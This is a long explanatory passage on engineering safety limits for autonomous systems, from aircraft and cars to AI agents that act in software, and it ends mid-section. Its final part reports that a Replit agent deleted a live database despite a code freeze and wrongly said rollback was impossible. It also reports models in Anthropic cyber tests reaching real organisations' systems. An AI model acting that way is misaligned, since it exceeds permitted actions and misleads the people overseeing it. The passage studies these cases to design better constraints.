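Engineers can rarely write an aircraft's safe set as a short formula, but the software can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it ends safely. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does this on F-16 fighters. It projects a recovery in which the aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. If the projected path comes too close to the terrain, the system takes over from the pilot.

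ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), which ASTM lists as active, gives drone makers a template. It adds an input manager, a component that checks sensor data before the monitor uses them. It also sets two boundaries. Recovery starts when the aircraft crosses the first, the trigger threshold, and crossing the second, the predefined bounds, counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. The gap between them has to allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

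ASTM also requires designers to work out the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which a monitor can detect a problem and a recovery function can handle it. Suppose a drone's monitor works day and night, but its recovery function is a landing guided by an ordinary camera, which works only by day. The system has no coverage at night, so the designer must make sure nobody uses it then. The operating envelope can be smaller than the coverage but should never extend beyond it.

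The monitor also needs a rule for returning control. If it hands control back as soon as the state is safe, the two controllers may alternate rapidly. Engineers call this chattering, and it can wear out motors. A latched system keeps the backup in control until a further condition is met, such as a clear flight path or a person's approval.

### Changing a command as little as possible

A basic Simplex system can be abrupt. The robot keeps going at full speed until the last safe moment, then brakes as hard as it can. A filter based on a control barrier function corrects the complex controller's command instead of replacing it. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the theory and applies it to cars and to robots walking on stepping stones. It starts with a function *h* of the system's state *x* that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it:

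safe set = {*x* : *h*(*x*) ≥ 0}

For the delivery robot, *h* can be *d* − *v*²/(2*a*), the distance it would have left after braking hard. The barrier condition is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

where *γ* is a positive number that the designer chooses. The robot may use up its spare distance, but the less it has left, the more slowly it must do so. When *h* reaches zero, the condition prevents it from falling any further. A larger *γ* makes the correction later and sharper. The general theory allows other increasing functions in place of *γh*, provided they are zero when *h* is zero.

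At each moment, the filter selects the command closest to the requested one among those that satisfy the condition and that the machine can carry out. For the robot, the condition limits the acceleration *u*:

*u* ≤ *a*(*γh*/*v* − 1)

The table shows the result at 1.5 metres per second when the software commands a steady speed, with *γ* = 2 per second and no reaction delay.

| Distance to edge (m) | Spare distance *h* (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) | What the filter does |
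|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 2.25 | 3.0 | Nothing |
| 1.50 | 0.75 | 0 | Nothing, but it would block a request to speed up |
| 1.05 | 0.30 | −0.9 | Brakes at 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 0 | −1.5 | Brakes fully |

If the software had already commanded braking at 1.2 metres per second squared at a distance of 1.05 metres, the filter would not change the command.

The hardest part is finding a suitable *h*. At every point in the safe set, the machine must have an available command that satisfies the condition, or the filter will eventually require more braking than the brakes can deliver. A filter can also leave a machine stuck. If a robot's route runs straight through an obstacle, the command to advance and the filter's correction may cancel out, stopping the robot indefinitely. This is itself a hazard for a delivery robot crossing a road. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies such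 unwanted resting points, as well as endless loops.

### Results from aircraft and robots

In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor shouted over the radio, but the student could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the Air Force had begun fitting the system less than two years earlier. One rescue does not establish a success rate, but a warning or an instruction could not have saved this pilot, who was unconscious.

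Singletary and colleagues tested a gentler system, Guardrails, on a modified F-16 in September 2024. It uses barrier-function theory but blends the pilot's command with a backup turn instead of searching for the closest safe command. The turn gets more weight as the safety margin shrinks. A test pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force.

The team counted all 14 tests as successes. The aircraft stayed inside its geofences and, in the altitude test, between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the software capped only the commanded g-force, which the aircraft overshot. Near the floor, Guardrails began correcting earlier than necessary, and the aircraft bobbed up and down while the pilot kept pushing against the limit. In some tests, the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, which the limits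 did not cover.

Fourteen tests are too few to show high reliability. Even if the tests were independent, 14 successes would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 19 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Singletary also heads 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of technology.

Cautious safety limits can reduce a factory's output. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm picking and placing objects near a moving person for 15,000 seconds. Under the standard separation rule, the arm averaged 15 percent of its planned speed and completed 41 laps. With a barrier filter that used the person's acceleration to predict the closest approach, it completed 994 laps.

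The faster robot achieved this partly by swerving off its path, which could send a real arm into a wall or another machine. A second version limited how far the arm could stray and slowed it along its path when necessary. It reduced the mean path error by 63 percent in simulation and by about half on a real arm. The gain in laps may also be larger than it would be in a factory, because the person's movements came from a recording and the person could not step aside when the arm stopped.

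Some backup controllers need to intervene only briefly. In a short test of three path-following runs in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), a Simplex system kept sideways deviations below a metre. Its backup took over three times in all, for at most 1.05 seconds.

Short tests are a poor guide to how many false interventions to expect in months of ordinary use, when real danger is rare. Suppose a delivery robot meets a real danger once in 10,000 trips, and its monitor stops it needlessly once in 1,000. About ten of every eleven stops would be false. Lift doors that reopen for no reason are tolerable, but an unnecessary pull-up during a military mission is serious. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Its designers therefore aimed to make it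 act only after an alert pilot would have, with less than 1.5 seconds left to avoid the ground.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

An automatic correction can also cause an accident. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they were mounted further forward, so they tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a wing stalls if that angle is too high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the controls feel as certification rules required. When the measured angle was too high in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It had the same parts as a limit on the angle of attack, namely a sensor, a threshold and an automatic correction, though it was not strictly a limit.

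The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS acted on only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed and killed 157 people.

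In its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed MCAS's reliance on one sensor among nine contributing factors. It also cited the sensor's faulty calibration, the lack of information about MCAS in pilots' manuals and training, and wrong assumptions about how crews would respond to a malfunction. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS and its false input for the second crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed about MCAS but thought the stated cause should also have included the crew's handling of the aircraft.

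In November 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required new software before the aircraft could return to service:

- The software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- MCAS acts only once each time the angle becomes too high.
- MCAS can never move the tail so far that the pilots cannot control the aircraft's pitch with the control column alone.

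The first change makes a false activation less likely. The other two limit the damage if one happens anyway, for example because both sensors are wrong in the same way.

A disagreement between two sensors shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. Disabling MCAS is an acceptable response because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without it. The delivery robot should instead stop if its two depth sensors disagree about a kerb, because continuing without edge protection would bring back the original hazard.

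The designers of Auto GCAS had ranked their requirements in an order that guards against this kind of accident. The system must first do no harm, then not interfere with the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. It may not start a recovery if equipment it depends on has failed, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery at any time.

### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

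The taxi pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise told the US road safety regulator in its recall report that the collision detection software had mistaken the impact for a side impact. Because of this error, the taxi moved out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. Engineers from the consultancy Exponent, working for the law firm that Cruise had hired to investigate, found that a side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view until the final stop, but the software did not classify or track them.

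The recall, in November 2023, covered 950 vehicles. The new software keeps the vehicle stationary after a collision of this kind. Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary road testing could easily miss something that rare. A hazard analysis was more likely to catch it, because pulling over with a person under the car is a plain example of a command given in the wrong context. Cruise never resumed its driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024, so the new software has had little driverless use.

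Brettin and colleagues argue that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings should not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if the vehicle ends up safely stopped. Cruise's taxi analysed its surroundings with cameras and software, but the analysis was wrong. After any collision, a better fallback would let the vehicle move only with positive evidence that nobody is under or touching it. Otherwise, the vehicle would stay still and call for help. This rule needs exceptions, since a car stopped on a railway crossing cannot safely wait there.

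### Independence, timing and conflicting limits

A fallback that relies on the same perception software as normal driving can fail just when the vehicle needs it. Suppose a controller and its monitor each miss a danger once in 1,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, both miss the same danger once in a million encounters. If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, such as low sun in a camera they both use, both miss it about once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often.

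Running two copies of the same program does not protect against a software fault, because both copies have it. *GURU* (2026) notes that such faults are the main concern about shared failures in nuclear plants' digital controls, and that the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise favours different algorithms or types of sensor over duplicates. On the delivery robot, a short-range ultrasonic sensor that measures the drop directly would be a better check on the cameras than a second neural network that uses the same images.

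Nagarajan and colleagues write that the monitor and backup must meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise need. If steering a drone calls for the highest level, the monitor and backup must reach it, but the neural network that normally steers need not. Verification is easier because the monitor and backup are smaller programs, but the required evidence is just as strict. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats run-time assurance as a complement to testing and verification, and ASTM advises designers not to use it to make up for a poor main controller.

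A correct command can also come too late. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues point out that designers often assume every control program finishes on time, although a busy processor may miss deadlines. They propose calculating how far the missed deadlines could push a machine off course and checking whether that is still safe. At 1.5 metres per second, the delivery robot travels 15 centimetres during each tenth of a second of delay. The designer also has to decide what the motors do while a command is late. A common policy is to repeat the last command, which is dangerous if that command was to drive on.

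Two built-in limits can require opposite actions. An aircraft about to hit the ground near a geofence may have to cross the geofence to avoid crashing. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, even if doing so breaks another limit. An integrated design could search for a manoeuvre that stays within both limits, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

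Neither approach helps when every available action is dangerous, as may happen when a delivery robot reaches an unmeasured trench halfway across a road.

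## Limits that depend on people following procedures

Many limits depend on people following procedures because no mechanism enforces them. For example, a dispatcher has to recall the delivery robots before dark, and a driver has to watch the road while the car steers itself. Such procedures rank below design changes in the usual order of precedence for safety measures, but every autonomous system relies on some of them, if only because somebody has to maintain the mechanisms that enforce the other limits.

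A curfew enforced by dispatchers works only if the company writes the rule down and teaches it, and whoever is on duty is able to follow it. A supervisor must also notice when they don't, and a breach must have some consequence.

The rule can weaken through drift. If a dispatcher recalls a robot five minutes late and nothing happens, five minutes late becomes normal, and ten starts to seem only slightly worse. More training won't help much, because the dispatchers already know the rule. Production pressure makes drift worse, since a dispatcher whose bonus depends on completed deliveries loses money by obeying the curfew.

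Inattention affects even people who want to comply, such as a dispatcher watching forty robots that have returned on time for months. Unclear authority causes trouble when people disagree. If sunset is ten minutes away, a robot is carrying somebody's medicine, and neither the dispatcher nor the shift manager knows who may cancel the trip, the easiest course is to let it continue. Most breaches do no harm, so supervisors can easily miss or forgive them.

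### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. It is a Level 2 system in SAE's classification, so the driver must supervise it constantly. In the owner's manual, Tesla described it as designed for highways with a central divider, clear lane markings and no cross traffic, and told drivers not to use it on city streets, on winding roads with sharp curves or in weather with poor visibility. But the software let drivers switch Autopilot on almost anywhere it could detect lane markings.

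The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, investigated four Autopilot crashes that happened between May 2016 and March 2019. Three of the drivers died. In two of the fatal crashes, at Williston and Delray Beach in Florida, a lorry crossed the highway and neither Autopilot nor the driver reacted. Both roads had the cross traffic that the manual excluded. At Delray Beach, more than 34 roads and driveways joined the highway within a five-mile area.

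After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended in 2017 that Tesla and five other carmakers build in safeguards to restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. The car, rather than the driver, would then enforce the same operational limit. This was technically possible because Level 2 cars can identify the type of road they are on.

The other five carmakers replied with the steps they were taking. Tesla had still not formally responded when the NTSB repeated the recommendation in 2020. It told investigators that such limits did not apply to driver assistance, "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment", and that Autopilot was safe on undivided roads if the driver stayed attentive. Tesla had a point, because ordinary cruise control also works on any road and nobody expects it to be restricted to certain ones. But this argument makes safety depend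 entirely on the driver's attention, and drivers have little reason to pay attention when the car steers itself well.

Tesla judged a driver's attention by the force of their hands on the steering wheel. In March 2018, at Mountain View in California, a car on Autopilot steered into the space between a highway and its exit ramp and hit the end of a barrier at 71 miles per hour (114 kilometres per hour). The driver had probably been playing a game on his phone. The car had not detected his hands for 43 percent of the last minute before the crash, but it gave no warning in that time because the software then allowed up to three minutes without hands in some highway conditions. Tesla later shortened the delay, but a car travelling at 90 miles per hour would still cover a quarter of a mile before the first alert.

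The NTSB can only make recommendations, as PBS noted in *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the regulator with power over vehicle defects. It told the NTSB that it had no plans for a method to verify that carmakers confined these systems to suitable conditions, and would act if it found a defect.

### Crash counts, a recall and later inquiries

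NHTSA did investigate Autopilot, and it published its conclusions in April 2024. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), its staff reviewed 956 reported crashes. They set aside 489, mostly because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. That left 467:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path | 211 |
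| The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road, and left the lane | 145 |
| The driver switched off the automatic steering, apparently by accident, and the car left the road | 111 |

Thirteen of the 211 frontal crashes were fatal, and 14 people died in them. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes, and in 59 of those an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to respond. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers 156 metres in five seconds, while a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 117 metres to stop. In 82 percent of the 135 crashes with usable records, drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

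These figures are strong evidence that the instruction to supervise was failing. They are weaker evidence about the rule on where to drive, because NHTSA did not break the crashes down by type of road. They also can't show whether Autopilot was more dangerous than ordinary driving, because Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that police record.

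NHTSA also compared Autopilot with rival systems. If a Tesla driver corrected the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off. Those rivals paused while the driver steered and resumed afterwards. Tesla's manual required drivers to stay involved, but Autopilot's design discouraged them from doing so.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot for a software update. The update strengthened the warnings and controls but did not restrict Autopilot to the roads described in the manual. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 percent, had received it by January 2026. That figure does not show whether drivers pay more attention.

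In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second inquiry because it doubted that the update was enough. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) describes the inquiry, which followed 20 crashes in updated cars and the agency's own preliminary tests. Without a mileage figure, those crashes do not prove that the update failed. The update had a weakness regardless of the number of crashes, because part of it worked only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse that choice.

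Later crashes involving Ford cars show that an engineered limit on where a system can be used does not prevent all crashes. Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on mapped stretches of divided highway, and a camera monitors the driver's eyes. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. Both Fords hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles per hour without braking.

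A brief glance at the road was enough to reset the camera system's distraction timer, and the system could classify looking at a phone held in front of the windscreen as watching the road. The driver in the second crash, in Philadelphia, was impaired by alcohol and driving at 72 miles per hour in a 45 mph work zone. Ford allowed hands-free driving in such zones and did not require the car's speed-limit assistance to be on.

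Confining a system to divided highways keeps it away from lorries crossing its path, but the driver still has to notice a stopped car. The NTSB now wants driver monitoring that adds up repeated short glances away from the road. It also wants federal guidelines that include maximum speeds for these systems.

Drivers can also face criminal charges. In 2026, Texas authorities charged a Tesla driver with manslaughter after his car hit a house and a woman died (Global News, *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home*, 2026). *Tödlicher Tesla-Unfall in Houston* (Felber, 2026) reports conflicting accounts of Autopilot's role, so the case is poor evidence about the system. A penalty that comes only after a death also does little to correct a habit that has gone unpunished for years.

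### The Uber test car

In March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe. The system kept changing its classification of her. The NTSB found that Uber had switched off Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking, restricted its own software's ability to brake hard, and relied on the operator in the driver's seat.

Uber worried that false detections would make the car brake violently for no reason, so when its software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator at the start of this delay. If, after that second, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gently rather than braking hard to lessen the impact.

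The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 miles per hour. The software also capped how quickly braking could build up, which limited how much the one-second delay mattered by then. A rough calculation suggests that braking at once would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 35 miles per hour under that cap, and to about 23 under the looser cap that Uber adopted later.

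Volvo's automatic braking system might have prevented the collision. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The system avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Engineers solved both problems within nine months of the crash.

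The operator had been told to watch the road with her hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and company policy banned phones. She had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in automated mode. Records show her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including about five of the last six seconds.

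Uber filmed its operators, but managers rarely checked the video unless somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and they retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

In autumn 2017, Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one, partly so that it could run more cars. The second person's main job was to record events on a laptop, but their presence would also have made it harder for the operator to watch television. Uber built another limit into the system, which would start only on a mapped route, so that limit did not depend on how alert the operator was.

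The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address complacency as contributing factors. Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB should not have named the operator as the cause, because so many uneventful laps made a loss of vigilance inevitable. "Inevitable" is too strong, since the operator chose to stream a show. But Green is right about prevention, because a replacement operator would have worked alone under the same oversight.

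Uber changed both its procedures and its technology before it resumed tests on public roads in December 2018:

| | At the time of the crash | After tests resumed |
|---|---|---|
| **Operators in the car** | One | Two |
| **Checks on attention** | Infrequent reviews of video | A chime after several seconds of looking away, and a report to the supervisor |
| **Driving time** | Up to 10 hours | Up to 4 hours a shift in the driver's seat, with a break after 2 |
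| **Top speed in tests** | 45 miles per hour | 25 miles per hour |
| **Uber's emergency braking** | Held off for one second | Immediate, even if it can only soften the impact |
| **Volvo's emergency braking** | Off | On |
| **Responsibility for safety** | The head of operations | A separate safety department |

In Uber's own simulation of the crash, revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman, but this tested the software against only one known event. Uber also introduced the changes together, on a one-mile loop, so it is impossible to tell from its later record which of them mattered most.

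### How well people supervise machines

The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* describes people as "poor monitors of automation". Experiments support this, though the reasons vary. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about 15 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than 25 percent after that.

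People can be worse at catching an automatic system's failures when its reliability is constant. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people carried out simulated flying tasks while an automatic system monitored the engines. They caught about 82 percent of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but about 33 percent when it stayed constant. People whose only task was to monitor the system did much better, so competing tasks seem to have been part of the cause.

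Those two figures illustrate how weaker supervision might offset part of an improvement in the machine. Suppose a car's automation makes a dangerous mistake every 100,000 kilometres and its driver catches 82 percent of these mistakes. A crash then follows about every 560,000 kilometres. If engineers make the automation ten times as reliable but the driver catches only 33 percent of its mistakes, a crash follows about every 1.5 million kilometres. The car is safer, but by less than a factor of three, so a company that assumed constant supervision would badly overestimate the gain.

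Better alerts help up to a point. A 2015 NHTSA study cited by the NTSB found that drivers were more attentive when prompted after two seconds of distraction than after seven. But in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues found that attention alone may not prevent a crash. Drivers on a test track supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The car ahead then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a large bag. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of 76 (28 percent) crashed while looking at the object.

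People may trust the car more on a test track than on a public road, so the true figure could be lower. The result still matters for the NTSB's proposals because a camera can detect where drivers are looking but not whether they expect the car to brake.

### Limits on the use of autonomous weapons

Some limits depend on conditions that no sensor can measure. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A weapon can measure its position and elapsed time, but not military advantage. If it can select and attack targets without further human action, a person has to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive before activating it.

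The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, in its 2023 version, and a position that the International Committee of the Red Cross published in 2021 handle this differently:

| | US directive | Red Cross position |
|---|---|---|
| **Targets** | No type of target ruled out in advance | No attacks on people, and limits on other targets, such as allowing only objects that are military by nature |
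| **Duration and area** | The weapon must keep to the time and area that its commander intends, or else stop or ask an operator | Legal limits on both |
| **Scale** | No separate limit | A legal limit |
| **Civilians nearby** | The general laws of war apply | Limits on the situations of use, such as allowing it only where no civilians are present |
| **Human role** | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Effective supervision, with time to intervene and switch the weapon off |
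| **Unpredictable weapons** | Testing, and senior review of many types | A ban |

The directive mostly regulates how the US military develops and approves weapons, and lets commanders set the limits of each attack. The Red Cross wants international law to set outer limits that no commander can relax. Neither gives a number for how long an attack may last or how large an area it may cover.

Limits on duration and area matter because a commander's information goes out of date. Suppose a commander sees at noon that a stretch of road is empty of civilians and sends a weapon to destroy any tank on it. If the weapon switches itself off after ten minutes, the road will probably stay clear of civilians while it is active. After six hours, refugees may be walking beside the tanks. A timer and a geofence can enforce the limits, but people have to set them and check the road for civilians.

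Supporters of the American approach can argue that fixed limits suit some uses badly, since a ship defending itself against missiles in open sea endangers few civilians however long its system stays on. Critics can reply that the law could set different limits for different uses, and that outsiders have almost no way to check whether judgement was "appropriate". The Red Cross position is stronger on this point, though its limits would also be hard to verify, because a government could change a weapon's timer after an inspection.

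Countries have not agreed on binding limits for autonomous weapons. When the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain unsettled. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attribute the weak result to opposition from the United States and Russia. Because the next stage also requires consensus, a single country can hold it up. For now, specific limits on these weapons depend largely on national policies such as the directive, which a government can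 rewrite on its own.

### What makes procedures hold

Company rules on phone use while driving provide some evidence about what works. The NTSB cites a 2018 comparison of vehicle fleets by the Network of Employers for Traffic Safety. Companies that banned phones had fewer crashes per mile, and those that also disabled them had fewer still. Companies also did better if they checked phone records after every crash, not only serious ones, and if drivers could lose their jobs for breaking the rule. Careful companies probably do many other things well, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of each measure, but the pattern fits what went wrong at Uber.

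Checks have to be frequent enough to catch a habit. If each shift has a 1 in 50 chance of being reviewed by a supervisor, an operator who uses a phone on every shift has a 36 percent chance of getting through 50 shifts unnoticed. Raising the chance of review to 1 in 10 reduces that to about half a percent. An alarm in the car works better, because it alerts the operator while there is still time to look up.

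Safeguards should also be on by default. In 2017 Apple gave iPhones a setting that silences messages while the owner is driving. In a survey the following year, only about one owner in five had set it to start automatically.

The delivery company could apply these lessons by giving its dispatchers a few rules, each tied to a hazard, and dropping any that nobody checks. Before a late trip, the fleet server could show the dispatcher the expected return time next to the sunset time and ask for confirmation. It should not do this for noon trips, or dispatchers will soon confirm without reading, much as doctors dismiss most drug alerts.

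Any dispatcher, remote operator or maintenance worker should be able to stop a robot without asking permission or losing a bonus, but only a named manager who is not responsible for delivery targets should be able to extend the curfew. Ten minutes before sunset, the dispatcher whose robot is carrying the medicine would then know to recall it, and to phone the manager if the delivery cannot wait.

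## Limiting AI agents that act in software

The delivery company could also hand some of its office work to an AI agent, a language model that can operate other programs. An agent that handles complaints might look up the order, decide whether to refund the customer, make the payment, and correct the address if the robot went to the wrong door. It could do harm through software alone by paying the wrong people, revealing where customers live, or deleting the order database with a single command.

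The company again has to decide what to limit and how to enforce each limit, but here a program, rather than a dispatcher, may be following the instructions.

### Permissions, isolation and instructions

| Limit on | What it covers | Built-in version | Version that relies on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abilities** | Deleting records | The agent has no tool or permission for deletion | "Never delete a record" |
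| **Abilities** | Changing orders | The agent's database login is read-only | "Do not edit orders" |
| **Abilities** | Reaching the internet | The network blocks every outside address | "Do not browse the web" |
| **Conditions of use** | Data | The lookup tool opens only orders with a live complaint | "Look only at the order in question" |
| **Conditions of use** | Hours | A scheduler runs the agent only when staff are on duty | "Do nothing after 6 p.m." |
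| **Conditions of use** | Spending | The payment system stops at £500 a day | "Keep refunds under £500 a day" |

The built-in limits on abilities are design constraints. The limits on data, hours and spending are operational limits, whichever way the company enforces them.

The sentences in the last column would go into the agent's prompt, which contains the model's instructions, so they are procedural enforcement. Suppose the model obeys the rule against deletion 99.9 percent of the time when deleting something would help it finish a task. Over 1,000 such occasions, the chance that it never breaks the rule is only about 37 percent. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses, so a strangely worded complaint that misleads one agent will probably mislead them all, whereas one dispatcher's lapse seldom spreads to the whole office.

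Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish an agent's agency, meaning what it can perceive and affect, from its autonomy, meaning how much it does without a person. They describe three ways to limit agency:

- **Tool provisioning** decides which tools the agent has. The complaints agent gets a refund tool but no deletion tool.
- **Tool fencing** restricts how the agent can use a tool. The refund tool rejects any payment above £50, whatever the model asks for.
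- **Write staging** puts changes in a pending list. A corrected address takes effect only when a member of staff confirms it.

Limits need to cover repeated actions as well as single ones. If a company only caps each payment at £50, its agent could still send a customer ten payments of £50, so the company also needs a daily cap.

The same model can have read-only access in one company and full write access in another. The design constraint therefore belongs to the deployed system, which includes the model, its tools and its logins. If a company later connects the agent to a new tool, the company has to check the constraints again, even though the model is unchanged.

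One of Safin and Balta's two worked examples is a public body's agent that classifies incoming documents and emails them to the right department. Its designers blocked every write operation the task did not need. They dropped human approval of each email as the classifier improved, and the agent now refers only low-confidence cases to an expert. Safin and Balta give no error rates for either arrangement. They treat the emails as reversible because the recipients can notice a misdirected document. That is reasonable inside one organisation, but the delivery company could not take back an email that gave one customer's address to another.

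Withholding a tool also protects less if the agent can write and run its own code. It can then delete data without a deletion tool if its database login permits deletion. The company should therefore set the limit in the database's own permissions, which apply however the agent connects, and keep more powerful logins off the agent's machine.

Isolating the machine where an agent runs its code limits the damage if the code does something unexpected. In *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, Wei (2026) examined 70 agent projects, nearly all open source, from a list fixed in March 2026. Seventeen percent ran the agent's commands directly on the host computer with no isolation, and 45 percent ran them only as a separate process. Another 31 percent used containers, which give a program its own restricted view of files and networks, and 7 percent used a more finely controlled sandbox.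 These percentages are shares of projects and don't measure how many people use each one.

Wei also reports that every project that used containers had software for checking actions against a policy, compared with 23 percent of the others. That link needs rechecking, because the paper says 89 percent of projects had both features, although only 31 percent used containers.

### Replit's deleted database

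In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. Replit's service lets people create software by describing what they want. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent also told him that he could not roll the database back, but he tried and the rollback worked.

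The freeze was an operational limit that depended entirely on the agent following an instruction. The agent was developing the application with write access to the live data, so a bad command could alter or delete real records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones. Masad also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the code.

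Separating the databases means a deletion during development destroys only test data, although it does not make an agent any more likely to respect a freeze. In the planning mode, an agent cannot change code, so it cannot break a freeze.

Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, and a single case does not show how often agents break such instructions. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can give a plausible but inaccurate account of its actions. Designers of such services can learn more from its false statement about the rollback, which shows why whoever is responsible for the data should be able to inspect and restore backups without going through the agent.

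### Anthropic's open test environments

In some of the cybersecurity tests run by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A misconfiguration left the internet connection open in some tests built by an outside partner, and models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had believed the tests were cut off from the internet, and the prompts described the exercise as a simulation without internet access.

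Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents the company found in July after reviewing 141,006 test runs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, added a fourth that the first search had missed. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

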